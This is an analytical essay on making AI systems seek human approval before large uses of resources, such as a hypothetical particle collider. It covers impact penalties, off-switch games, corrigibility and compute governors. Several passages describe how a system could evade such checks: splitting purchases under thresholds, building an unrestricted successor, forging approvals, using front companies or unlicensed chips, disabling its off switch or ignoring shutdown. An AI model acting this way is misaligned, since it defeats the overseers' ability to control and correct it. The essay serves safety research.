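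I think the reply is right only if the approvers, and whoever enforces their decisions, survive the disaster. A virus that killed most people would leave nobody to refuse the next request, and human extinction is permanent whether or not a machine rules afterwards. The reply also barely addresses another possibility that Sienicki and Sienicki describe, in which people hand over one decision after another until they can no longer take them back. If a government lets an AI system draft its budget and later stops reading the drafts, the system gains influence over far more than 15 billion francs without buying anything.

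The rule could also list acts that need permission however few resources they use, such as publishing certain biological designs, contacting military commanders or accepting authority over a public budget. But such a list covers only the acts its writers thought of, a weakness that a resource trigger was meant to avoid.

### Measuring impact

Researchers have explored impact measures as a more general way to decide which actions need permission. These formulas score how much an action changes the world or the options available in it. In principle, one formula could cover a collider, a forged message and a drained lake without anyone having to list them.

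One of the best-known approaches is attainable utility preservation. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) assume that designers will sometimes give a system the wrong goal and correct it later. The correction comes too late if the system has already made the right goal unreachable, for example by breaking an expensive machine in a factory. But breaking the machine would also hinder many other goals, so a system that stays about as able as before to achieve a wide range of goals will probably stay able to achieve the right one, even if nobody has told it what that is.

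The designers choose some auxiliary goals, numbered 1 to $n$, which can be random. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the most that the system could achieve on goal $i$ if it took action $a$ in situation $s$ and then pursued only that goal. Let $\varnothing$ be the action of doing nothing. The penalty for an action is the total change in these abilities:

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|.$$

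The system then maximises its ordinary reward $R$ minus a scaled version of the penalty:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

Dividing by the sum of the abilities under inaction removes the arbitrary units if the sum is positive. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts.

The vertical bars mean that gains in ability count as well as losses. Turner and colleagues include gains because a system that prevents its own shutdown becomes more able to achieve almost anything. A system that acquires factories does too, so the formula penalises the pursuit of power as well as damage.

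Suppose the physicists' system can choose to do nothing, reanalyse the old data or build the collider. It has three auxiliary goals unrelated to physics. The table uses invented figures to show how well it could achieve each goal after each choice.

| Auxiliary goal | Do nothing | Reanalyse the data | Build the collider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply homes with electricity | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| Grow wheat | 10 | 10 | 7 |
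| Manufacture cars | 10 | 12 | 16 |
| Total change | 0 | 3 | 15 |

Building the collider reduces the electricity and farmland available, but it leaves the system with workshops and contractors that could make cars. Its total change is 15, and dividing that by 30 gives a score of 0.5. Reanalysing the data scores 0.1. Suppose the collider is worth 1 to the physicists and the reanalysis 0.7. With $\lambda=1$, the collider's net value is 0.5 and the reanalysis's is 0.6, so the system reanalyses the data. With $\lambda=0.5$, the net values are 0.75 and 0.65, so it builds the collider. The choice changes at $\lambda=0.75$, and the designers can't use physics to decide whether to set $\lambda$ above or below that.

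Designers can avoid choosing $\lambda$ by requiring approval. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) suggests treating a high score as a sign that the designer should give feedback, instead of simply subtracting the score from the reward. If the trigger were 0.2, the system would reanalyse the data without asking but would need permission for the collider. The designers still have to choose a threshold, but setting it somewhat too low leads to unnecessary questions, whereas setting $\lambda$ too high can stop the system from doing anything.

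Turner and colleagues tested the method in five simple grid worlds. In one, a robot could take a shortcut that pushed a crate irreversibly into a corner. In others, it could bump into a person or disable its own off switch. An ordinary learning agent did all three. The full version of the method passed all five tests with random auxiliary goals, and in a simpler version as few as five such goals were enough to avoid side effects. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) applied the method to larger simulated worlds, where an agent with a single random auxiliary goal completed its task and avoided many side effects with modest overhead. These results are encouraging for such crude goals, but the agents could not persuade anyone or think about how the formula worked.

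### Where impact measures fail

Comparing a system's actions with inaction causes several of the known problems. Inaction isn't always safe, as Lindner and colleagues illustrate with an AI system driving on a motorway. Similarly, a half-dug tunnel may flood if the system stops the pumps. Letting it flood would score zero because the system would be doing nothing, while keeping it dry might require permission. The system therefore needs standing permission to keep things safe while it waits for an answer.

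The timing of the comparison matters too. If a system compares the world with how it would be had the system never acted, it may undo its own work. In a standard example, a robot earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then puts the vase back, so it breaks as it would have without the robot. Turner and colleagues avoid this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step. But then a system that opens a door, letting in wind that will knock over a vase, is penalized when it opens the door and gets no credit for closing it.

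Looking only one step ahead can also miss delayed effects. In one of the paper's examples, the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, and the system has two steps in which to disable its off switch. With the paper's usual setting for how much the future counts, disabling the switch now is worth 250 and waiting is worth 249, because the system could still disable it at the next step. The penalty is therefore only 1, even though disabling the switch determines whether the system runs forever or stops. The remedy is to simulate several steps ahead, but the score then depends on the simulation's accuracy.

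Another problem gets worse as systems become more capable. In a chaotic environment, small actions have large consequences that are hard to predict. A system that can trace them in detail will find that almost everything it does changes the world a great deal, including the weather. A penalty based on the score would then stop the system from doing almost anything, and a trigger based on it would produce a request for nearly every action. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing probabilities of outcomes instead of single histories, which they believed nobody had yet implemented. They don't want to make systems worse at prediction, because a system has to foresee its side effects to avoid them.

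The size of an effect also doesn't show whether it is good or bad. In Lindner and colleagues' example, an AI system runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste. It chooses a process that produces a small amount of poison over one that releases a larger amount of oxygen. This matters less if size only triggers a request for approval, since a human can then judge whether the effect is good. But the human would be asked about the oxygen and might never be asked about the poison.

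Attainable utility preservation also measures the system's *own* abilities, which may not change when other people lose theirs. If none of the system's auxiliary goals involves helium, the shortage at the hospitals adds nothing to the measured impact. *Be Considerate* (2021) addresses this gap with an agent that chooses its actions partly by what another agent can still achieve afterwards, which may prevent some harm to that other agent. To use this as a trigger for requesting approval, the system would need a good model of the people who live above the tunnel.

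A superintelligence might also game the formula. The researcher Stuart Armstrong has described a system that builds a second, more powerful system to pursue the same goal and hold the first one back. The first system's measured abilities stay the same, so its penalty stays low even though the second system is unrestricted. Adding up spending by purpose could still cover this case if the second system needed a lot of hardware.

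Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the system's estimates of its own abilities with scores from several outside overseers, which can be smaller AI models, simple safety checks or any other source of a number. A meter that counts money or energy could be one of them. The penalty for an action is the total difference between its scores and those of a cautious default action, such as deferring to a human. The weight on the penalty then changes with experience:

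$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta(\ell_t-\alpha),$$

where $\ell_t$ is the harm at step $t$, from 0 to 1, $\alpha$ is the rate of harm that the designers will accept, and $\eta$ determines the size of the adjustment. If $\alpha$ is 0.05, a fully bad outcome raises the weight by $0.95\eta$ and a harmless one lowers it by $0.05\eta$. The two balance when one outcome in twenty is bad. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of harm will not exceed the target, provided that enough caution reliably prevents harm. In a software-repair test, weaker overseers successfully constrained a stronger agent that was working against them.

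That guarantee is useful for an agent that edits code thousands of times, because the overseers can find a bad edit and the agent will be more cautious with the next one. It offers little protection against a single ruinous act, because the weight rises only after something has gone wrong, and by then a superintelligence may have done harm the world can't recover from.

### How many requests a trigger produces

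The many ways round a high threshold are a reason to set a low one. The cost is the number of requests. Suppose that the number of actions above size $T$ falls in proportion to $1/T$, so that

$$N(T)=\frac{k}{T}$$

for some constant $k$. A trigger ten times lower then brings ten times as many requests. If a threshold of 10 million francs produces one request a week, a threshold of 1 million produces ten and a threshold of 100,000 produces a hundred.

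The additional requests also cover less money each. Under the same assumption, the total value of the actions between $T/10$ and $T$ is

$$\int_{T/10}^{T} x\,\frac{k}{x^2}\,dx = k\ln 10 \approx 2.3k,$$

whatever the value of $T$. One request a week at 10 million francs makes $k$ equal to 520 million francs a year. Lowering the threshold to 1 million adds 468 requests a year and covers another 1.2 billion francs of spending. Lowering it again, to 100,000, adds 4,680 requests and covers the same amount again. If each request takes one person a day to study, and people work 220 days a year, the approvers need about a quarter of one person's time at the highest threshold and 24 full-time staff at the lowest. A tired or hurried staff will also read each request less carefully.

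The $1/T$ pattern is only an assumption. If the number of actions fell as $1/\sqrt{T}$, a tenfold cut in $T$ would roughly triple the number of requests, and if it fell as $1/T^2$, the same cut would multiply them by a hundred. A system that preferred not to ask would also change the pattern by making more purchases just below the threshold.

Adding up spending by purpose prevents splitting and also reduces the number of requests. With a threshold of 500,000 francs per order, the collider would generate 15,000 requests, but as one project it needs only one, plus another whenever the plan changes substantially. Approvers will be tempted to reduce the number further by making projects even larger, but an approver who signed a single 20-billion-franc request for "fundamental physics" might not know that it included a collider.

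## Whether the system has reason to ask

The second premise, that the system waits for an answer, could hold because the system wants to wait. Developers can train a system to wait, but if it has a firm goal of its own, a possible refusal is an obstacle to that goal. The rule would be much safer if asking helped the system get what it wanted. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed that asking can help a system that wants whatever is best for a human but isn't sure what that is.

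### The off-switch game

The game has two players, a human and a robot that tries to do what is best for her. The robot is considering an action whose value to the human is $U$, which may be negative. She knows $U$ but can't describe her preferences precisely enough to program them, so the robot has only probabilities for what $U$ might be. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action to her and wait. If it waits, she either lets it act or switches it off. The value to her of the robot being off is zero.

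In this game a refusal shuts the robot down, which is more drastic than turning down a collider. But *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) points out that the game models any situation in which a machine can leave a decision to a human.

A rational human allows the action if $U$ is positive and refuses if it is negative, so asking yields $\max(U,0)$. Whatever $U$ turns out to be, $\max(U,0)$ is at least as large as $U$ and at least as large as 0. The same must hold for the averages:

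$$E[\max(U,0)]\ \ge\ \max(E[U],\,0).$$

The left side is the value of asking, and the right side is the best the robot can do without asking. Asking is strictly better if the robot thinks $U$ could be either positive or negative.

Suppose a system thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the collider would be worth 10 to people, and a 10 per cent chance that it would be worth −100 because the tunnel would drain a city's groundwater. Building it without asking has an expected value of $0.9\times10-0.1\times100=-1$, and doing nothing has a value of 0. A perfect approver would allow the collider only if it would benefit people, so asking has an expected value of $0.9\times10=9$.

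The system asks because the answer gives it information about $U$, so this works even if the system doesn't value obedience. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast a human at the switch with lightning, which might also turn the robot off but gives it no information about its plan. An approver who signed 95 per cent of requests without reading them would be as uninformative as lightning. Asking that approver is worth −0.95, so the system would do better to drop the project. If the project looked good on average, it would do better to build it without asking. Careless approvers therefore undermine the second premise as well as the third.

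### When the approver makes mistakes

Most approvers are somewhere between perfect and useless. Let $a_+$ be the chance that the approver allows a good action and $a_-$ the chance that they allow a bad one. Wängberg and colleagues derive the value of asking, which in this notation is

$$P(U\ge 0)\,a_+\,E[U\mid U\ge 0]\;+\;P(U<0)\,a_-\,E[U\mid U<0].$$

If the approver passes 95 per cent of good requests and 20 per cent of bad ones, asking about the collider is worth $0.9\times0.95\times10-0.1\times0.2\times100=6.55$. That is less than the 9 it would be worth with a perfect approver, but still much better than building at once or doing nothing.

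The result changes if the system is certain that the collider is good.

| System's belief | Build at once | Do nothing | Ask a perfect approver | Ask the fallible approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of +10, 10% chance of −100 | −1 | 0 | 9 | 6.55 |
| Certain of +10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 9.5 |

A system that is certain about $U$ no longer has a reason to ask a fallible approver, because the approver can only make things worse, by refusing a good collider one time in twenty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring is best for a robot with no doubt about $U$ only if the human is perfectly rational. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch. A superintelligence might likewise see its approvers as too unreliable to defer to.

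If $q$ is the probability of the bad outcome, building the collider at once is worth $10-110q$ and asking the fallible approver is worth $9.5-29.5q$. Asking is better than building at once when $q$ is above 1 in 161, or about 0.6 per cent. If the bad outcome were ten times worse, that threshold would fall to about 1 in 1,600. This favours a rule about large projects, since the more damage a project could do, the less doubt the system needs in order to ask. When $q$ is above about 32 per cent, the system does better to abandon the collider than to ask, because the approver might mistakenly say yes.

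Designers might therefore try to make the system less sure of itself than the evidence warrants, but raising its estimate of the danger from 10 to 40 per cent would make it abandon a collider that is probably good, without telling anyone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that exaggerated doubt reduces its usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from.

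Their model also assumes that asking carries no penalty. Freedman and Gleave showed in 2022 that the main results depend on this assumption, and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) subtracts a penalty from the value of deferring. If the penalty for waiting is 1, the system should ask even a perfect approver only when the chance of disaster is above 1 per cent. A system with no uncertainty would lose by asking anyone. Slow approval is therefore itself a safety problem, because each month of delay widens the range of confidence levels at which the system prefers to go ahead without asking.

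### What only the system knows

In the original game the human knows everything the robot knows, which would hardly be true of a superintelligence and its approver. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, removed that assumption. In their example, an AI assistant helps a woman delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code for the job suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

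| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she must answer without knowing which code it has. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth 2, so she agrees. The overall average is 1. The pair do best if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, which raises the average to 1.75. The assistant then acts without asking her half the time, even though she is perfectly rational and they have exactly the same goals.

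A more informative request would fix this. If the assistant could say which code it had, she would approve only the two good combinations, and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that an AI that can pass on everything it has observed can leave every decision to a rational human. But in some of their cases, giving the human more information or letting the AI send a short message makes the AI defer less often. No request can contain everything a superintelligence knows about the rock under Geneva, and adding a few fields to the form won't necessarily make the system more willing to submit it.

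### A system with the wrong goal

Everything so far assumes that the system wants what is best for people. Gans notes that this assumes there is no conflict of interest, and without one there is no control problem. Developers would certainly try to build a system with that goal, but they might make a mistake.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example in which a sign error in the reward formula makes a system ignore human orders. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.) The system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. People know which value is correct, and the system can learn it from their orders. But there is a one-in-ten chance that the programmers have typed a plus for a minus, in which case the system calculates that the risky action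 is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever anyone orders. The loss of 50 therefore happens in 5 per cent of cases and lowers the average outcome by 2.5. Since no case can yield more than 2, the average is negative however well people give their orders. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty system has no reason to obey it.

The collider example gives the same result. If a sign error makes the system count the drained groundwater as +100, it values building at once at $0.9\times10+0.1\times100=19$ and asking a perfect approver at 9, because it correctly expects the approver to refuse in the case it values most. If it had to ask someone, it would prefer the fallible approver, whom it values at 10.55 because he sometimes approves the bad collider.

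Tests would probably reveal a reversed sign before anyone gave the system 15 billion francs. But Carey notes that a mistaken prior (the probabilities a system starts with) can cause the same problem. A system that initially gave zero probability to the idea that groundwater matters could never learn that it does, because evidence can't raise a probability of zero. It might perform well for years before failing on its first tunnel.

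Carey then tries several repairs. Hard-coding the system to obey a shutdown command makes the average positive again, at 0.9, but the system still avoids situations where people can give the command, if it can. Offering a large reward for shutting down makes even a system that is working properly shut down. A subtler repair, called utility indifference, gives the system exactly as much reward for shutting down as it would have expected from carrying on. The system then has no reason to resist the command, but very small considerations decide whether it keeps the shutdown button. People stay in control if getting round the button takes a little effort, but lose control if the system can reuse the button's parts for something slightly useful. Likewise, a system that valued a refusal as much as an approval would accept either answer, but it might skip the request to save a day's work.

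These are problems of *corrigibility*, an AI system's disposition to accept correction, refusal or shutdown. Carey concludes that it is important to look for systems whose obedience depends on far fewer things working correctly, such as one small module that engineers have verified. If obedience relies on the system's uncertainty about human values, its whole model of those values must be sound, and people want a veto mainly for cases in which it isn't.

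### A system that has finished learning

Even a system with no programming errors might eventually stop needing the approver's answers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. With other sources, the robot might disable its off switch, learn what she wants and then decide for itself. If the collider's designer could determine $U$ by reading geological surveys and studying how people value their water, deciding alone would be worth 9 to it, while asking the fallible approver would still be worth 6.55.

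The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, developed this into an objection called the problem of fully updated deference. It was responding to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the Berkeley group led by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch game paper. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the objection with an AI that is programmed to satisfy human preferences and announces that it will fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour, though it isn't quite sure which colour that is. This AI has a reason to ask people about the colour but none to ask whether they want the paperclips. Similarly, a physicists' system could ask long, sincere questions about where to put the collider without ever asking whether to build it.

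The objection leads to a dilemma for designers, who have to give the system some starting beliefs about human values and some way of learning from evidence. If these eventually lead the system to the right values, it no longer needs permission, and if they lead it to the wrong ones, it will become confident in those and treat a refusal as the approver's mistake. Giving it doubt that no evidence could remove doesn't help either, because an approver's answer is also evidence and so couldn't remove the doubt. A system that can foresee the end of its learning also has a reason to avoid being shut down before then.

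That last point is weaker against an approval requirement than against an off switch. A system that is refused a collider can keep learning and apply again, so it loses less by accepting the decision than one that is shut down and can't use anything it would have learned later.

Another reply is that people may know facts the system lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe that even a robot that knew a human's preferences exactly could choose a disastrous action if it lacked key information that the human had. This gives a system of roughly human ability a lasting reason to ask, but for a superintelligence the reason weakens as its knowledge grows.

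People may also care about being asked. Suppose building the collider without permission is worth $d$ less to them than building it with permission. The certain system then gets $10-d$ by going ahead and 9.5 by asking the fallible approver, so it asks if $d$ is greater than 0.5. If people do value being asked, learning more about them would strengthen this motive. But the system still has to learn the right value of $d$, and the dilemma applies to that as much as to anything else it learns about them.

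### Asking people or predicting their answers

A system that understands people well could predict what its approver would say and act on the prediction. Christiano and Yudkowsky debated on Arbital whether that would be good enough.

Christiano thinks real consultation soon becomes impractical if every medium- or long-term decision needs human input. People would need help from other AI systems to decide well, and those systems would have their own decisions to refer to people. He expects the human effort to grow exponentially. If each decision depended on three more, there would be 243 decisions five levels down.

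A rule limited to large uses of resources mostly avoids long chains of approvals and harmful delays. The AI systems that help an approver assess a proposal for a particle collider would read reports and do calculations, which use too few resources to need approval themselves, so the chain would stop after one step. A request that comes once in a decade can also wait for a person to decide.

Christiano also argues that asking adds little once predictions are good. He considers a system that works safely with human involvement, then modifies it to consult a human only occasionally and otherwise to predict the answer and act as if it had received it. His weak claim is that the modified system fails catastrophically only if it makes a wrong prediction or the original would have failed too. His strong claim is that, if the people behave sensibly, the wrong prediction would also have to look *obviously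 and badly* wrong. He concludes that a strictly superhuman AI would not need actual human involvement.

Yudkowsky (2015) mostly accepts the weak claim but adds conditions. A person who has answered 99 questions may answer the next one differently from a person who hasn't seen them. For example, an approver might allow a hundred small helium purchases one at a time, then object to the next because she remembers the others. She would not have those memories if the system had only simulated her earlier answers.

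He also doubts that a bad error would look bad to the system. He imagines ten barrels that only the human can see into. The first nine hold red balls, and she says "red" each time. The tenth holds white balls, the system predicts "red", and she is appalled. Given the system's data, "red" was a reasonable guess. Small errors can also add up. Suppose a person has a 1 per cent chance of raising a vital objection in any round. Over 100 rounds, the chance that she raises it at least once is $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63 per cent. A system that always predicts her most likely answer will never raise it. A system that sampled from her possible answers would object about as often as she does, though perhaps to the wrong plans.

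Christiano expects the errors in a system's predictions to be mild, because it needs only the vaguest understanding of people to guess that they don't want it to kill them. In a post on Arbital, he describes the right behaviour as surrounded by a huge range of "good enough" behaviours, such as asking the user what to do and not manipulating them. He thinks a system that starts with any of these will eventually reach the right behaviour. Carey replies in a comment that this may hold for a system that picks from the sorts of things people ordinarily do, but that a system searching for the *best* action could still find a catastrophic one.

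Yudkowsky's main objection is also about search. He expects that a system searching for plans people would approve will find one that they would approve by mistake and that would kill them. This could happen even if the system predicted their approval perfectly. Arbital's *In defense of maximization* likewise warns that approval is only a stand-in for good consequences, and that the highest-scoring action may be one the overseer misunderstands. Christiano agrees that something may go wrong if the system optimises its plans to avoid being classed as objectionable, but he thinks such optimisation "should never ever happen".

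So they disagree about how well the systems people ought to build will predict humans at the critical moments, and about whether designers can get a useful system without also creating a powerful search for whatever wins approval. If designers can do that, the mild errors Christiano describes are plausible. Otherwise, even a perfect prediction of the approver's answer is dangerous.

Yudkowsky's objection about search also counts against real approval, since a real person can approve a fatal plan by mistake just as a simulated one can. Consulting a human only removes the risk of mispredicting their answer. That is still worth doing for a collider, because one prediction error could be ruinous and asking is a small burden by comparison. Yudkowsky also argues that even a system better than people at answering any well-defined question has reason to keep asking them, because they may still have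 better values than it does, and it can't correct for that by being clever.

### Restraint without permission

An AI system that cares nothing for human preferences may still hold back. In Gans's model, such a system won't switch on a power-seeking AI that it couldn't control. Gans says that whoever switches on an AI has a control problem if three conditions hold: the AI's interests differ from its activator's, it becomes stronger than its activator, and it wants more resources than its activator and everyone weaker than its activator hold combined. A paperclip-making AI that switched on such a subordinate would have the same problem, because the subordinate would take everything and leave no paperclips. The paperclip AI does switch on research AIs, which don't directly accumulate power and which it can still deny resources.

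Gans thinks that if the paperclip AI gave its subordinate the goal of handing over what it acquires, this would fail for the same reason that an order for a million paperclips does. The subordinate could never be sure it had gained enough power, so it would use up resources getting more.

The result is fragile because it depends on the subordinate being certain to be disloyal. If controlling all the world's resources would let the first AI make a thousand times as many paperclips, and it values each paperclip equally, then the gamble is worthwhile once the chance of loyalty is just over one in a thousand. A superintelligence good at aligning other AI systems would have less reason for restraint than one that is bad at it. Gans acknowledges that the original danger returns if an AI can improve itself while keeping its goals, and says his paper can't settle whether it could.

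This kind of restraint also wouldn't lead the system to ask permission. It would stop the AI from seizing resources, and Gans concludes that the AI would then have to get them through voluntary trade, so its existence couldn't make humans worse off. But trade can hurt people outside it. The system could satisfy his model by buying the land, magnets and helium for its collider from willing sellers, and still leave the hospitals without helium.

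## What stops a system that does not ask

A system that sees no reason to ask for permission may still be unable to proceed without it, because the bank won't release the money or the chips won't run. The second premise can therefore hold even for a system with the wrong goal, as long as something outside the system blocks every unapproved use of resources.

### Two ways to enforce the rule

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) summarises Bostrom's two classes of possible controls on a superintelligence. Motivation selection gives the system goals or principles that lead it to behave well. Capability control limits what it can do, for instance by isolating it, running it on inferior hardware or setting tripwires that shut it down. An approval requirement is a form of motivation selection if the system enforces it on itself, and a form of capability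 control if it is enforced from outside.

A self-enforced rule can cover anything the system does. A system disposed to ask will ask before digging a tunnel, and also before sending a forged message to a general, which uses almost no resources. But the rule works only if training produced the intended disposition and that disposition persists when the system learns, modifies itself or makes copies. AI agents exceeded their authorized scope in several incidents in 2026, including some cited in *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026).

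An externally enforced rule can work whatever the system's motives are, but only if every route to the resource passes a checkpoint, whoever runs the checkpoint knows when to demand approval, and the system can't take over the checkpoint or talk its way past it. The bank must also be able to tell the physicists' signature from the system's imitation of it. Breckenridge and colleagues proved in October 2026 that a service can guarantee human approval only through a trusted component that the agent can neither reach nor forge, and that even this isn't always enough. A physicist who signs in person at a bank counter might meet that condition, but an email from her account would not if the system manages her email.

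Using both kinds of enforcement is safer than using one, though by less than it may seem. Suppose the trained rule has a 10 per cent chance of failing and the external block fails in 1 per cent of tests. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.1 per cent. But if the tests covered only ordinary mistakes, their results are a poor guide to a superintelligence that has abandoned the trained rule to get the collider, because it will also look for a way round the block. If it succeeds half the time, the chance that both fail is 5 per cent, fifty times higher.

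### Where someone can refuse

Banks can stop a large project early, since most begin with paying someone. A bank can hold every transfer above a limit until the approver signs, but it has to know which accounts an AI system controls. The system might work through a company whose human directors follow its advice, split its payments to stay under the limit, or hold money outside the banks.

Procurement is a better checkpoint where there are few sellers. In *How to not build AGI*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre points out that one firm, ASML, makes the machines that etch advanced AI chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures the vast majority of those chips. Only a few companies build very large tunnel-boring machines, so a government could require each of them to see proof of approval before delivering one, which would be impractical for every firm that sells concrete.

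A planning authority can refuse a building permit no matter who is paying, and its inspectors can visit the site. But it normally considers matters such as traffic and groundwater. It would have to be told to check whether an AI system is behind the project and whether the right person has approved it. A system could also look for a country where one official can waive the permit.

A grid operator can refuse to connect a site to the electricity supply or disconnect it later. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates rough monitoring of power use as possible now. Training the language model BLOOM took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. Meter readings alone can't show whether a load like that is a training run or a climate simulation. A system with its own generators wouldn't need the grid, although infrared images could still reveal the heat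 from an undeclared data centre.

The simplest checkpoint for chips is the cloud company that rents them out. Cloud companies already suspend accounts and limit what customers can use. Ansari reports that software has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. A customer can also move to another country's cloud or run its own chips. *The Closing Window* (2026) therefore recommends that governments limit direct sales to small buyers and encourage those buyers to rent instead, which would keep the chips in a few large data centres that governments can track.

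These checkpoints add the most protection when each one verifies approval independently. If the bank, the planning office and the grid operator all accept the same electronic certificate, a system that can forge it gets past all of them.

### When outsiders would notice a collider

A collider like the one CERN plans would give outsiders many opportunities to notice it. If the system built at the pace of human engineers, they might see the following:

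| Stage | What outsiders could see | Who could refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Years before digging | Test boreholes, land purchases, a planning application, a request for a grid connection | Landowners, planning authorities, the grid operator |
| Start of digging | Delivery of tunnel-boring machines, new access shafts | Equipment makers, contractors, building inspectors |
| Up to about 12 years of construction | Lorries, heaps of rock, a large workforce or many robots | Courts, road authorities, banks that release money in stages |
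| Installation | Large orders for magnets, cooling equipment and helium | Specialised suppliers |
| Start of operation | Electricity demand on the scale of a city | The grid operator |

The tunnel would be out of sight, but the builders would have to put the rock somewhere, and that would be very hard to hide from people living nearby. Sixteen million tonnes over 12 years is about 3,650 tonnes a day, or more than 180 loads for a 20-tonne lorry.

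A superintelligence might dig much faster. At ten times the speed, it would finish the work in about 14 months and fill more than 1,800 lorries a day. People would notice sooner, but a court that took two years to rule would still be too late. Outsiders therefore need the power to halt work while they decide, and the best time to use it is before digging starts.

Few other uses of resources are this easy to notice. If a system rents another 10,000 chips in an existing data centre, the only outward signs may be a larger bill and a higher meter reading. This is one reason to build the check into the chips.

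### A governor for large computing clusters

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes that large computing clusters should need regular permission from a remote "governor". His aim is to prevent anyone from building a superintelligence, which he considers inherently uncontrollable. The same mechanism could, however, restrain one that somebody had built anyway. His example of how governments might introduce it has four steps:

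1. The US government asks companies to stop any new training run that might exceed $10^{27}$ arithmetic operations, and urges other countries to do the same.
2. Within about a year, companies must register every run above $10^{25}$ operations, and chip makers must add controls to their hardware and its software. A cluster with fast internal connections that can perform $10^{18}$ operations a second then needs the governor's regular permission.
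3. The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips agree to create an international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and require their own chip makers to meet the same standards.
4. The hardware reports its use directly to the agency as well as to its owner. The agency can lower the limit if better algorithms make the same amount of computing more dangerous, or raise it if developers can guarantee safety.

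The permission would work like prepaid credit. The cluster sends the governor a record of its use and a request for more computation. If the governor agrees, it returns a digitally signed licence for a fixed amount. The chips count down as they work and stop when the licence runs out unless a new one has arrived, so nobody has to send a command to switch the system off. The chip seller would be the governor by default, but the chips could require signatures from several governors, say three out of five.

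About 100 of Nvidia's newest chips, worth roughly $5 million at the 2025 prices Aguirre gives, would reach the threshold of $10^{18}$ operations a second. Such a cluster would need 116 days to perform $10^{25}$ operations and nearly 32 years to perform $10^{27}$. A cluster a hundred times faster, at the speed limit Aguirre proposes for running AI systems, would perform $10^{27}$ operations in 116 days. If each licence lasted an hour, the governor would have almost 2,800 opportunities to refuse during that time.

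The governor approves an amount of computing and doesn't necessarily know what it is for. Aguirre says that oversight could be limited to usage records, without access to data or models. The governor of the physicists' system might therefore see heavy use of computing without learning that the system was designing a collider. But a government could make computing licences depend on compliance with other resource rules. If inspectors found an unapproved tunnel, the governor could withhold the next licence, and the system would lose the computing power it needed to continue. The same penalty would work for any other resource rule, provided that the system had no unlicensed chips to move to.

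That condition would be hard to meet for years. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that chips already in circulation will keep working long after new ones include the controls. It also notes that a chip can check its licence offline and needs a connection or a physical delivery only for renewals.

Chips can also work together without the fast connections that would bring a cluster under the rule. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers on different continents, using ordinary internet connections. It isn't clear whether this method can work for the largest models. A superintelligence that has finished training and only needs to run may find it even easier to spread itself out.

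### How much of the governor exists

Aguirre believes that the relevant chips already contain the hardware needed for a first version. Ansari examined 20 proposed controls on AI hardware and is more cautious. In those ratings, the parts that a governor would rely on are at very different stages:

| Part | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cloud companies' usage records and power to refuse service | Available now |
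| Finding a chip's location from signal delays | Near-term in software; tamper-resistant hardware needs research |
| Counting operations securely on the chip | Needs research |
| Chips that stop or slow down when a licence expires | Needs research |
| Several parties that must all sign before a training run starts | Speculative |

Nvidia's H100 chips count their own operations, but the counters are designed for finding faults, and anyone with access to the chip's firmware interfaces can reach them, so they offer little security against an adversary. In a stronger design, about 10,000 small security blocks on each chip would check licences, and each could disable a part the chip needs. With 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would use half a per cent of an H100's 80 billion. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room for protection against attackers who measure a block's power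 use or disturb its voltage.

No working prototype of a chip with a secure meter existed. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to become widespread. If work began in 2026, they would become widespread between about 2031 and 2034. The delay matters because the plan depends on only a few companies making advanced chips, and Ansari estimates that this may stop being the case between 2032 and 2036.

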